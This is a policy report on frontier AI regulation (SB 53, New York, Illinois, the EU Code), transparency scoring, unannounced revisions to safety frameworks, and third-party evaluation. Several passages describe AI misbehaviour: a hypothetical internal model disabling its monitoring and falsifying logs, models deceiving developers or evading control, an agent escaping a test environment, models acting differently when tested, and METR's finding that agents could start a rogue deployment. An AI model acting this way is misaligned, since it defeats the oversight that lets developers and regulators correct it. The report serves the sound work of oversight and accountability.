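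A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new company could raise several billion dollars from investors and train the most capable model in the world, but have to disclose only those seven facts to the public because it had not yet sold anything. The legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they instructed the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that "large frontier developer" continues to mean a well-resourced one. The legislature would have to change the law for any of these updates to take effect.

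The penalty clause has a related gap, because it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but isn't liable for the fine. New York's law also limits its fines to large developers, according to a summary by IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same.

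Latham & Watkins, another law firm, considers the thresholds in the three states materially identical, so a company covered by one state will almost certainly be covered by the others if it does business there. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the cost of supervision. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

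The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and does not depend on revenue. The EU presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", though the provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can add models below it. EU law therefore covers well-funded newcomers that are exempt from most of SB 53, if they put their models on the European market.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

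Most of the duties in the state laws depend on two definitions, which are the same in all three. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to harm on one of two scales. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

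- it provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretence) if a human had done it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

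The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as loss of property.

Some serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the second item doesn't apply on a literal reading, because humans are supervising the attack. The item probably does apply if the gang gives one instruction and the model carries out the rest. The phrase "a single incident" also excludes harms that build up gradually, such as a thousand small frauds that together cost $2 billion.

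A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

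The first three require that harm has already happened. If spies copied the weights of the most dangerous model in the world and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Only the fourth covers a near miss, the kind of event that Kolt and colleagues particularly wanted developers to report, and it applies only when the model has deceived its developer. An AI agent that openly broke out of its test environment, entered another company's computers and injured nobody would probably not qualify. (SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which counts theft of weights that leads to property damage.)

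European law uses broader terms. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes one that leads directly or indirectly to a single death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code, signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

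### One model under SB 53

Suppose that the company that ran the hospital-network test earns $20 billion a year, which makes it a large frontier developer. Before the model exists, it must already have a framework on its website. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including:

- how the company sets capability thresholds and tests for them;
- what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
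- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get round the company's oversight.

The company's framework sets the threshold at 20 successes in 40 attempts.

In February the company's staff start using the finished model in their own research. The company doesn't have to publish anything until it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. On 1 March the testers record 14 successes in 40 attempts. Software crashes caused nine of the 26 failures.

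At the end of March, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company has told the office that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The hospital test measures what an outside attacker could do with the model, so the company could reasonably argue that the test doesn't belong in a summary about internal use. The state may therefore still know nothing about it.

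The company releases the model on 1 June and must publish a transparency report by that day. The report has to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this is sufficient. "The model succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts, which is below our threshold" seems an adequate summary of the result. SB 53 doesn't specifically require the company to mention the crashes. The state's Attorney General could argue that leaving them out was materially misleading, which the law forbids, but the ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

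The company may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

Suppose an engineer discovers on 10 August that a copy of the model used inside the company has switched off the software monitoring it and falsified the logs. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this. If the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 August. If the copy were also inside a hospital's systems and patients were in imminent danger, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

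New York's deadline for the first report would be 13 August. Under the amended bill from the New York State Senate (2026), the 72-hour period can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A California company that spent three weeks investigating could therefore argue that it discovered the incident only at the end, which would be harder to argue in New York.

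The brief incident report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. Californians can't obtain it through a public records request. Instead, the Office of Emergency Services will produce yearly reports with anonymised and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's equivalent reports begin in 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 2029 for Illinois.

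### What the laws leave to the developer

SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The company has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but it could set one at 10 successes in 40 attempts or at 39. It also chooses the tests, the number of attempts, whether to repeat attempts that crashed, and which safeguards are strong enough. SB 53 would not prevent the release of a model that exceeded every threshold if the company's framework allowed it.

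SB 53 adds a duty to follow the framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, and can be fined for breaking its own rules. Before the law, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment.

The same duty discourages precise promises. A company that writes "we will not release a model that succeeds 20 times in 40" can be shown to have broken its promise, while one that writes "we will consider appropriate safeguards" almost certainly can't. New York's legislators may have had this in mind when they required a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where California asks how the developer "approaches" it. New York's Department of Financial Services can also issue detailed rules, a broader power than California gave any agency.

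A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Our example company could raise its threshold from 20 to 30 on 1 May, release a model that scored 25 on 15 May, and explain the change on 31 May. This would look bad, and the public record would help a critic show it, but the law would not stop a company from moving its threshold under competitive pressure.

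The European Code also lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but gives them less freedom in how they decide. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must define measurable risk tiers, estimate when its models will reach the next one, and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests. The Commission's AI Office receives the full reasoning, except for redactions required by national security law. If the Commission isn't convinced, it can demand more information, evaluate the model itself, and ultimately order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The public sees less than the regulator, and sometimes less than it would under SB 53, because signatories publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

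*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors, treats many of these open points as choices California can still make as it implements SB 53. They include which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. The report warns that early choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also recommends that California develop better ways to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The recommendation about incidents looks the most urgent, given how much harm has to happen before a developer must report one.

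The report's contributors are close to its subject. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state working group whose recommendations SB 53 put into law, and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. They know the law unusually well but are hardly neutral about whether the approach is sound.

### What the legislators gave up

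SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that would have made developers liable for some severe harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the later bills' focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

The legislature weakened it further before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that answered opponents' concerns:

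- removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- excluding models below the computing threshold;
- taking away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers.

New York's law changed even more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The law that takes effect in 2027 does not include this ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

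Critics conclude that the states kept disclosure requirements but dropped the protections. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and asks whether regulation centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. That question is fair, but the scores are less persuasive because they count principles such as data stewardship, which a law about catastrophes had little reason to cover.

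Defenders reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety rules. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology, and Singer and his co-authors agree that regulation should not end with this law. Defenders can also point out that SB 53 leaves existing liability in place, so someone injured by a model can still sue its developer for negligence and cite the published framework as evidence.

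A modest law that legislators can build on may well achieve more than a strict one that a governor vetoes. The defenders' best evidence is that Illinois adopted audits less than a year after California dropped them in 2025, with a start date two years earlier than the one California had abandoned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws.

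But the defenders' argument depends on SB 53 producing the evidence that future laws will need, and the critics have reason to doubt that it will. Incidents that injure nobody mostly go unreported, and the reports developers do file are confidential. In 2028, a legislator who wants to know whether frontier models are becoming harder to control will have only anonymized incident totals and what companies chose to disclose in their system cards.

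### Enforcement so far

For the first seven months of 2026, California was the only one of the four jurisdictions that could fine a frontier developer for breaking its disclosure duties. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. It can also fine a company that answers an information request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. New York and Illinois can't enforce their disclosure laws before 2027.

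In California, New York and Illinois, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private citizens to sue over violations. The fines are small for companies of this size. At $20 billion a year, our company earns $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. The European maximum, 3% of turnover, would be $600 million. The American penalties apply per violation, so several breaches could add up, but a state would have to prove 600 violations at California's maximum to match that figure.

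Detection may be a bigger problem than the size of the fines. Singer and his co-authors describe California's approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53 gives officials few ways to verify. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, and the Attorney General can sue over a false statement or a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law itself gives neither of them a right to test a model or see routine test logs. They would have to learn of the nine crashed attempts from an employee, or through an investigation once they had some reason to suspect the company.

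Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't easily judge enforcement either. A lawsuit would be visible, but if a developer reported an incident late and the Attorney General decided not to sue, outsiders might not find out. The yearly reports will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so they can't show how many companies failed to report.

### Can the federal government override the states?

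President Trump's administration has opposed state regulation of AI since before any of these laws took effect. His executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state rules that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Their methods include Justice Department lawsuits and, as IAPP reports, cuts to federal broadband funding. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the order a threat to both the California and the New York laws. In 2026 the White House followed the order with a policy framework, in which it proposed that federal law displace state laws, including those on AI development.

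An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers remain bound unless a court strikes the law down or Congress displaces it. State legislators have continued to advance bills. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois state senator who sponsored SB 315, had dismissed a threat from Trump. The governor signed her bill on 6 July, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks despite the federal opposition.

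Congress could change these requirements. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, contains transparency and incident-reporting duties much like those of the states. According to the Institute for Law & AI, another section would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation administer a system of independent audits, which would go beyond the laws in California and New York. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written while the Illinois bill was awaiting signature, judged the draft's prospects uncertain, partly because overriding state law is so sensitive.

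State officials in California and New York can already accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own reporting rules, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would go further and accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own act, but only if that rule also required independent audits. Developers would then write one set of reports instead of three. If Congress displaced the state laws without creating an equivalent duty, American developers would again decide for themselves what to disclose, except where the European rules applied.

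## How much do developers reveal, and can readers rely on it?

Outsiders learn about frontier models mostly from documents the developers write. Researchers have measured how many kinds of information companies disclose, how good their safety frameworks are, and whether they tell readers when they change a promise. These measurements can't show whether the companies' statements are true, because the researchers worked only from what the companies published or agreed to send them.

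### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since October 2023, a team from Stanford, Princeton and other universities has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third and latest edition. It has 34 questions about the resources that go into a company's flagship model, such as training data and computing power, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about what happens after release. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. The index scores only disclosure, so a company that publishes its risk thresholds gets the point however high it set them.

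In 2025, two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then dispute its score or supply more information.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported the 2025 average, but the averages alone don't show a decline because the team changed its method every year.

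In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's rise to this change. The Index therefore caused part of the improvement it measured, which was good for transparency but makes the trend harder to interpret.

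Of the 100 questions used in 2025, nine were unchanged, 36 were adapted from older ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter; for example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development.

The team also scored a different set of companies each year, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, with only nine in both. The four newcomers scored low, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and Midjourney and xAI at 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, which would have roughly halved the fall from 58. Among the nine returning companies, IBM and Writer improved and the other seven fell, by between two points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral).

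There is better evidence that companies have become less open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, but only 30% agreed to in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

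Taking part probably raises a company's score. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points in 2025 by responding to the researchers' initial assessment. Six companies submitted no report, so the researchers looked for the information themselves and also gave the task to an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Specialists can evidently miss information that a company has published, and a hospital or a state legislator looking for it would probably do worse.

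### What the scores show about dangerous models

The total score is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because many questions concern other things, such as water use and payments for licensed data. The table shows how many points six companies earned in the most relevant categories, along with training compute for comparison.

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards in the model (of 5) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Training compute (of 9) |
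|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The paper also gives Anthropic's total as 43 in one passage, but 46 fits its other figures.)

OpenAI has a lower total score than Google but discloses more about risks and safeguards. IBM earned the highest score in the Index's history, partly by revealing everything the team asked about training data and computing. But IBM estimates that one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model, so IBM's score is weak evidence of how open a company would be about a model that might be dangerous.

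Only four of the 13 companies tested their model for risks before release and published the results with it. Seven published risk thresholds, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. These figures describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they predate SB 53 and the EU's power to fine.

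Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry safety body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. If so, publishing rankings can shame companies into disclosing enough to avoid last place, but it won't lead them to disclose everything.

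### Promises that change without notice

A company that publishes a safety framework gets credit for its promises but can revise them later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

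A change counts as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Correcting spelling or renumbering a section doesn't count. Zhu compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, and sorted the changes into three classes.

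Suppose our company with the hospital test raises its threshold from 20 successes to 30:

- If its changelog mentions that the threshold is now higher, the change is announced.
- If the changelog says only "we have updated our cyber threshold", the change is partially announced, because readers learn what moved but not in which direction.
- If the changelog refers only to "various improvements", the change is silent.

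The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version doesn't:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic updated its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate). Only nine of the old version's 69 commitments carried over without a material change.

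Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about this revision and explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause on its own, but it didn't mention some other changes. The old policy required a full assessment whenever a model had gained a certain amount of "effective compute" (a measure of the resources behind a model) or after six months of further improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule of reports every three to six months but didn't say that it had dropped the compute trigger. It also didn't say that it had removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

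### How much goes unannounced

Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. In the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent under the strict reading and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The rates fall to 49% and 20% if the unit is a section of the document instead of a single commitment, because a section counts as announced when the company announces any one change in it.

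Zhu also recorded the direction of the changes. Across all twelve revisions, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, these 230 cases would make up 48% of all changes. The 48% isn't a better estimate, since a new commitment may be trivial, but the 75% alone doesn't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

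Under the strict reading, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient reading, the figures are much closer, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear that a commitment had become weaker than to make clear that one had become stronger. This pattern is based on only 54 strengthenings, two of them in OpenAI's revision.

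The individual cases are easier to judge than the averages:

- OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. In the next version this became a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned it.
- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number, and its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".
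- Meta stated plainly in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But it had earlier replaced its version 1.1 with a different text under the same version number, which narrowed the range of models the framework covered.

The Meta changelog shows that a company can announce an unwelcome change in one line. Longer explanations don't seem to help much. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate was only weakly related to the length of the company's account and more strongly related to the number of separate changes the account listed, but eight cases are too few to be sure of either relationship.

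The most complete account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked the redline for the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. Under the strict reading, Anthropic's written summaries did not announce two of the five. But a redline also marks trivial edits, so readers have to work out which edits matter.

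Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, since developers can meet the existing duties to explain revisions without doing so. This would take little work, because the people revising a framework already know most of what they are changing. It would also make it harder to drop a commitment by accident.

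### How far to trust the silent revision rate

The strict rate looks fairly robust, but the lenient one depends heavily on judgement. The lenient rate was 53% after the first round of coding, then fell to 30% when Zhu re-examined disputed entries and reclassified many from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, because both classes count the same towards it.

Zhu worked alone, wrote the rules, made the final decisions and knew what result the study was meant to test for. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's direction, and two further Claude models served as second coders on a sample of 50 entries, so no other human checked the classifications independently. The second coders largely agreed with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether a company had announced them, agreement was 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect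 and 0 is chance, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. But this disagreement changes the estimate by only a few points, since the second coders' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%.

Also, nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for comparable documents, such as aviation manuals or bank policies, so 64% might be normal for long corporate documents.

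The rate is not evidence that companies meant to hide anything. Zhu considers an explanation from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Changelog writers would then describe the changes they intended and overlook the rest. This would explain why some changes go unannounced, but not why companies announce weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Older sociological work on organisations whose public image differs from their practice would explain both. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and notes that the writers may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

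### Grading the frameworks

A company could announce every change to its framework and still have a bad one. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and five co-authors scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Zhu calls this the most thorough assessment so far. Like Zhu's study, it covers only the standing policies, not system cards.

Detailed criteria are useful because the frameworks differ so much in form. One company may define a "capability threshold" as a number while another describes it in a paragraph, so a reader comparing them needs to ask the same questions about both.

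But a score applies only to the version that the researchers read. According to Zhu's records, six of the twelve developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) published a new version between December 2025 and July 2026, so their old scores may be based on promises that no longer exist. Stelling and her co-authors listed the changes that two developers had made between versions, and observed that without changelogs an outsider can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it. Zhu advises researchers to state which version they scored and to score again after each revision.

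### Models in use inside the company

The transparency index covers one released flagship model per company, so a more capable model that staff already use would not affect the score. Framework revisions can also change what readers learn about internal use. Anthropic's written summaries of version 3.1 of its framework left out two changes, one of which concerned which internal models its risk reports have to cover.

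SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European Code requires a description of how the developer uses a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what information to include. It proposes 15 questions about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of models that perform "privileged tasks". These tasks shape the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could insert weaknesses into the company's code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

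Charnock and colleagues include publicly released models, because these can do just as much damage from inside the company. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A system card would miss work that isn't tied to a particular release.

They give priority to four questions that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

1. What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor for, and how will it respond?
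2. How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth seems the most valuable, because the answer includes a number that readers can track over time. If our example company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in March and 55% in June, readers would learn that human oversight was shrinking, even if they knew nothing else about the model. A company could answer the other three with general statements that stay the same for years.

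There are reasonable objections to publishing all this. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal use, rivals may conclude that it is automating its research and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would let developers share such figures only with regulators, or with outside assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements. A detailed description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it, so they suggest a general public summary and a fuller private report.

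Concerns about reputation are harder to deal with, because a duty to disclose weaknesses can discourage a company from looking for them. Confidential review reduces this problem, but Charnock and colleagues concede that some of it remains because the regulator may also dislike what it reads.

Some developers already disclose part of this information voluntarily. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Anthropic has reported that it tested Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems for 24 hours before using the model widely inside the company, and that its staff averaged a fourfold gain in productivity from it. Publication is therefore possible, but readers can't compare these disclosures because each company chose what to reveal.

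Readers also cannot easily verify what developers report about internal models. Independent researchers can test a public model and may notice if the developer's claims are wrong, but nobody outside the company can test an internal model without the developer's cooperation. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers still have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic, because a regulator would first need some reason to suspect that a report was wrong.

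### Seeing without knowing

A reader can have a great deal of information and still not understand what matters. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made this criticism in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which, as Zhu summarises it, argues that the ideal of transparency confuses seeing with knowing. In the hospital test, for example, readers of the system card see the 14 successes but not the crashes.

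Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, develop a similar criticism of laws that require companies to describe their training data. They identify three gaps:

- **Specification.** The required information may not serve the law's purpose. California requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, but this doesn't tell anyone whether the data includes theirs.
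- **Enforcement.** Officials may be unable to check what a company says. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so questioning the model won't reliably reveal what it was trained on.
- **Impact.** A company can comply fully and carry on exactly as before, and the public may not understand or use what it publishes.

Safety disclosures also have specification and enforcement gaps. There is a specification gap when a law requires a company to explain why its framework changed but not what changed. There is an enforcement gap wherever only the company holds the test logs.

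The third criticism applies less directly to safety frameworks. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with nutrition labels and cite research that found most people can't make sense of the mass of information such rules produce. Millions of shoppers have to understand a nutrition label, but a safety framework can be useful if a few dozen regulators, researchers and journalists read it carefully. The more serious danger is that these readers will understand it but have no power to act.

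The main reply to the critics is that even a flawed document gives people a standard to hold a company to. An auditor can compare the company's conduct with its framework, and a court can use the framework as evidence. Both can do this even if the public doesn't understand the document or the company wrote it in bad faith. A false statement can be more useful to a regulator than silence if the law forbids false statements and the regulator can prove the company made one.

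This reply depends on someone keeping the old versions. An auditor who works only from the current framework will treat every silent change as the normal standard. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the website that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against the texts. Zhu's public archive of frameworks reduces this problem, but it contains only what Zhu could find.

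The promises also have to be precise enough that it is clear when a developer breaks them. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds, such as Google DeepMind's "2x". xAI had promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, but it replaced this with a general process for deciding whether a risk is "acceptable", which has no number for a court to check.

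## Can outsiders check what developers say?

Outsiders have four main ways to check a developer's statements: reading its published documents, testing its model remotely, reviewing its own risk report, or working inside the company. Anyone can read the documents or test a model that is on sale. Deeper access requires the developer's cooperation, and developers have usually set conditions on what evaluators may publish.

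### Four levels of access

A careful reader of the documents can spot contradictions and dropped promises, but not what the documents leave out, such as the nine crashed attempts in the hospital test.

In remote testing, evaluators send a model tasks over the internet and study what it does. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its account before publication (METR, 2026).

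A remote tester could repeat the hospital test with stable software. The model succeeded in 14 of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, or 45%. If the crashes were unrelated to the model's performance, 40 attempts without crashes would produce about 18 successes on average and would reach the threshold of 20 about a third of the time. The tester would learn that the model is closer to the threshold than "14 out of 40" suggests, but not why the company's figure was lower.

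Remote testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is not enough. Testing at that stage comes too late for the risks that arise when the developer uses the model internally, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

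Evaluators can learn about those procedures by reviewing a company's own risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A reviewer in this position can judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. The public never sees vetoed reviews, so the published ones may be unusually favourable.

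Evaluators who work inside the company can read the test logs and ask the engineer what happened. Of the four methods, only this one is likely to reveal the crashes if the company has not mentioned them.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's broadest assessment combined remote testing with private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and concerned the risk from AI agents inside these companies. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code.) According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company supplied:

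- access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought;
- non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and published it in May. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. These terms were better than METR's usual ones, but they did not become standard. A month later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

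METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its private information. If six companies had started and the two with the most alarming results had left, the public would have seen a report on four and had no way of knowing that the other two had taken part.

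Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It removed several details that supported its main claims, and did not mark each omission.

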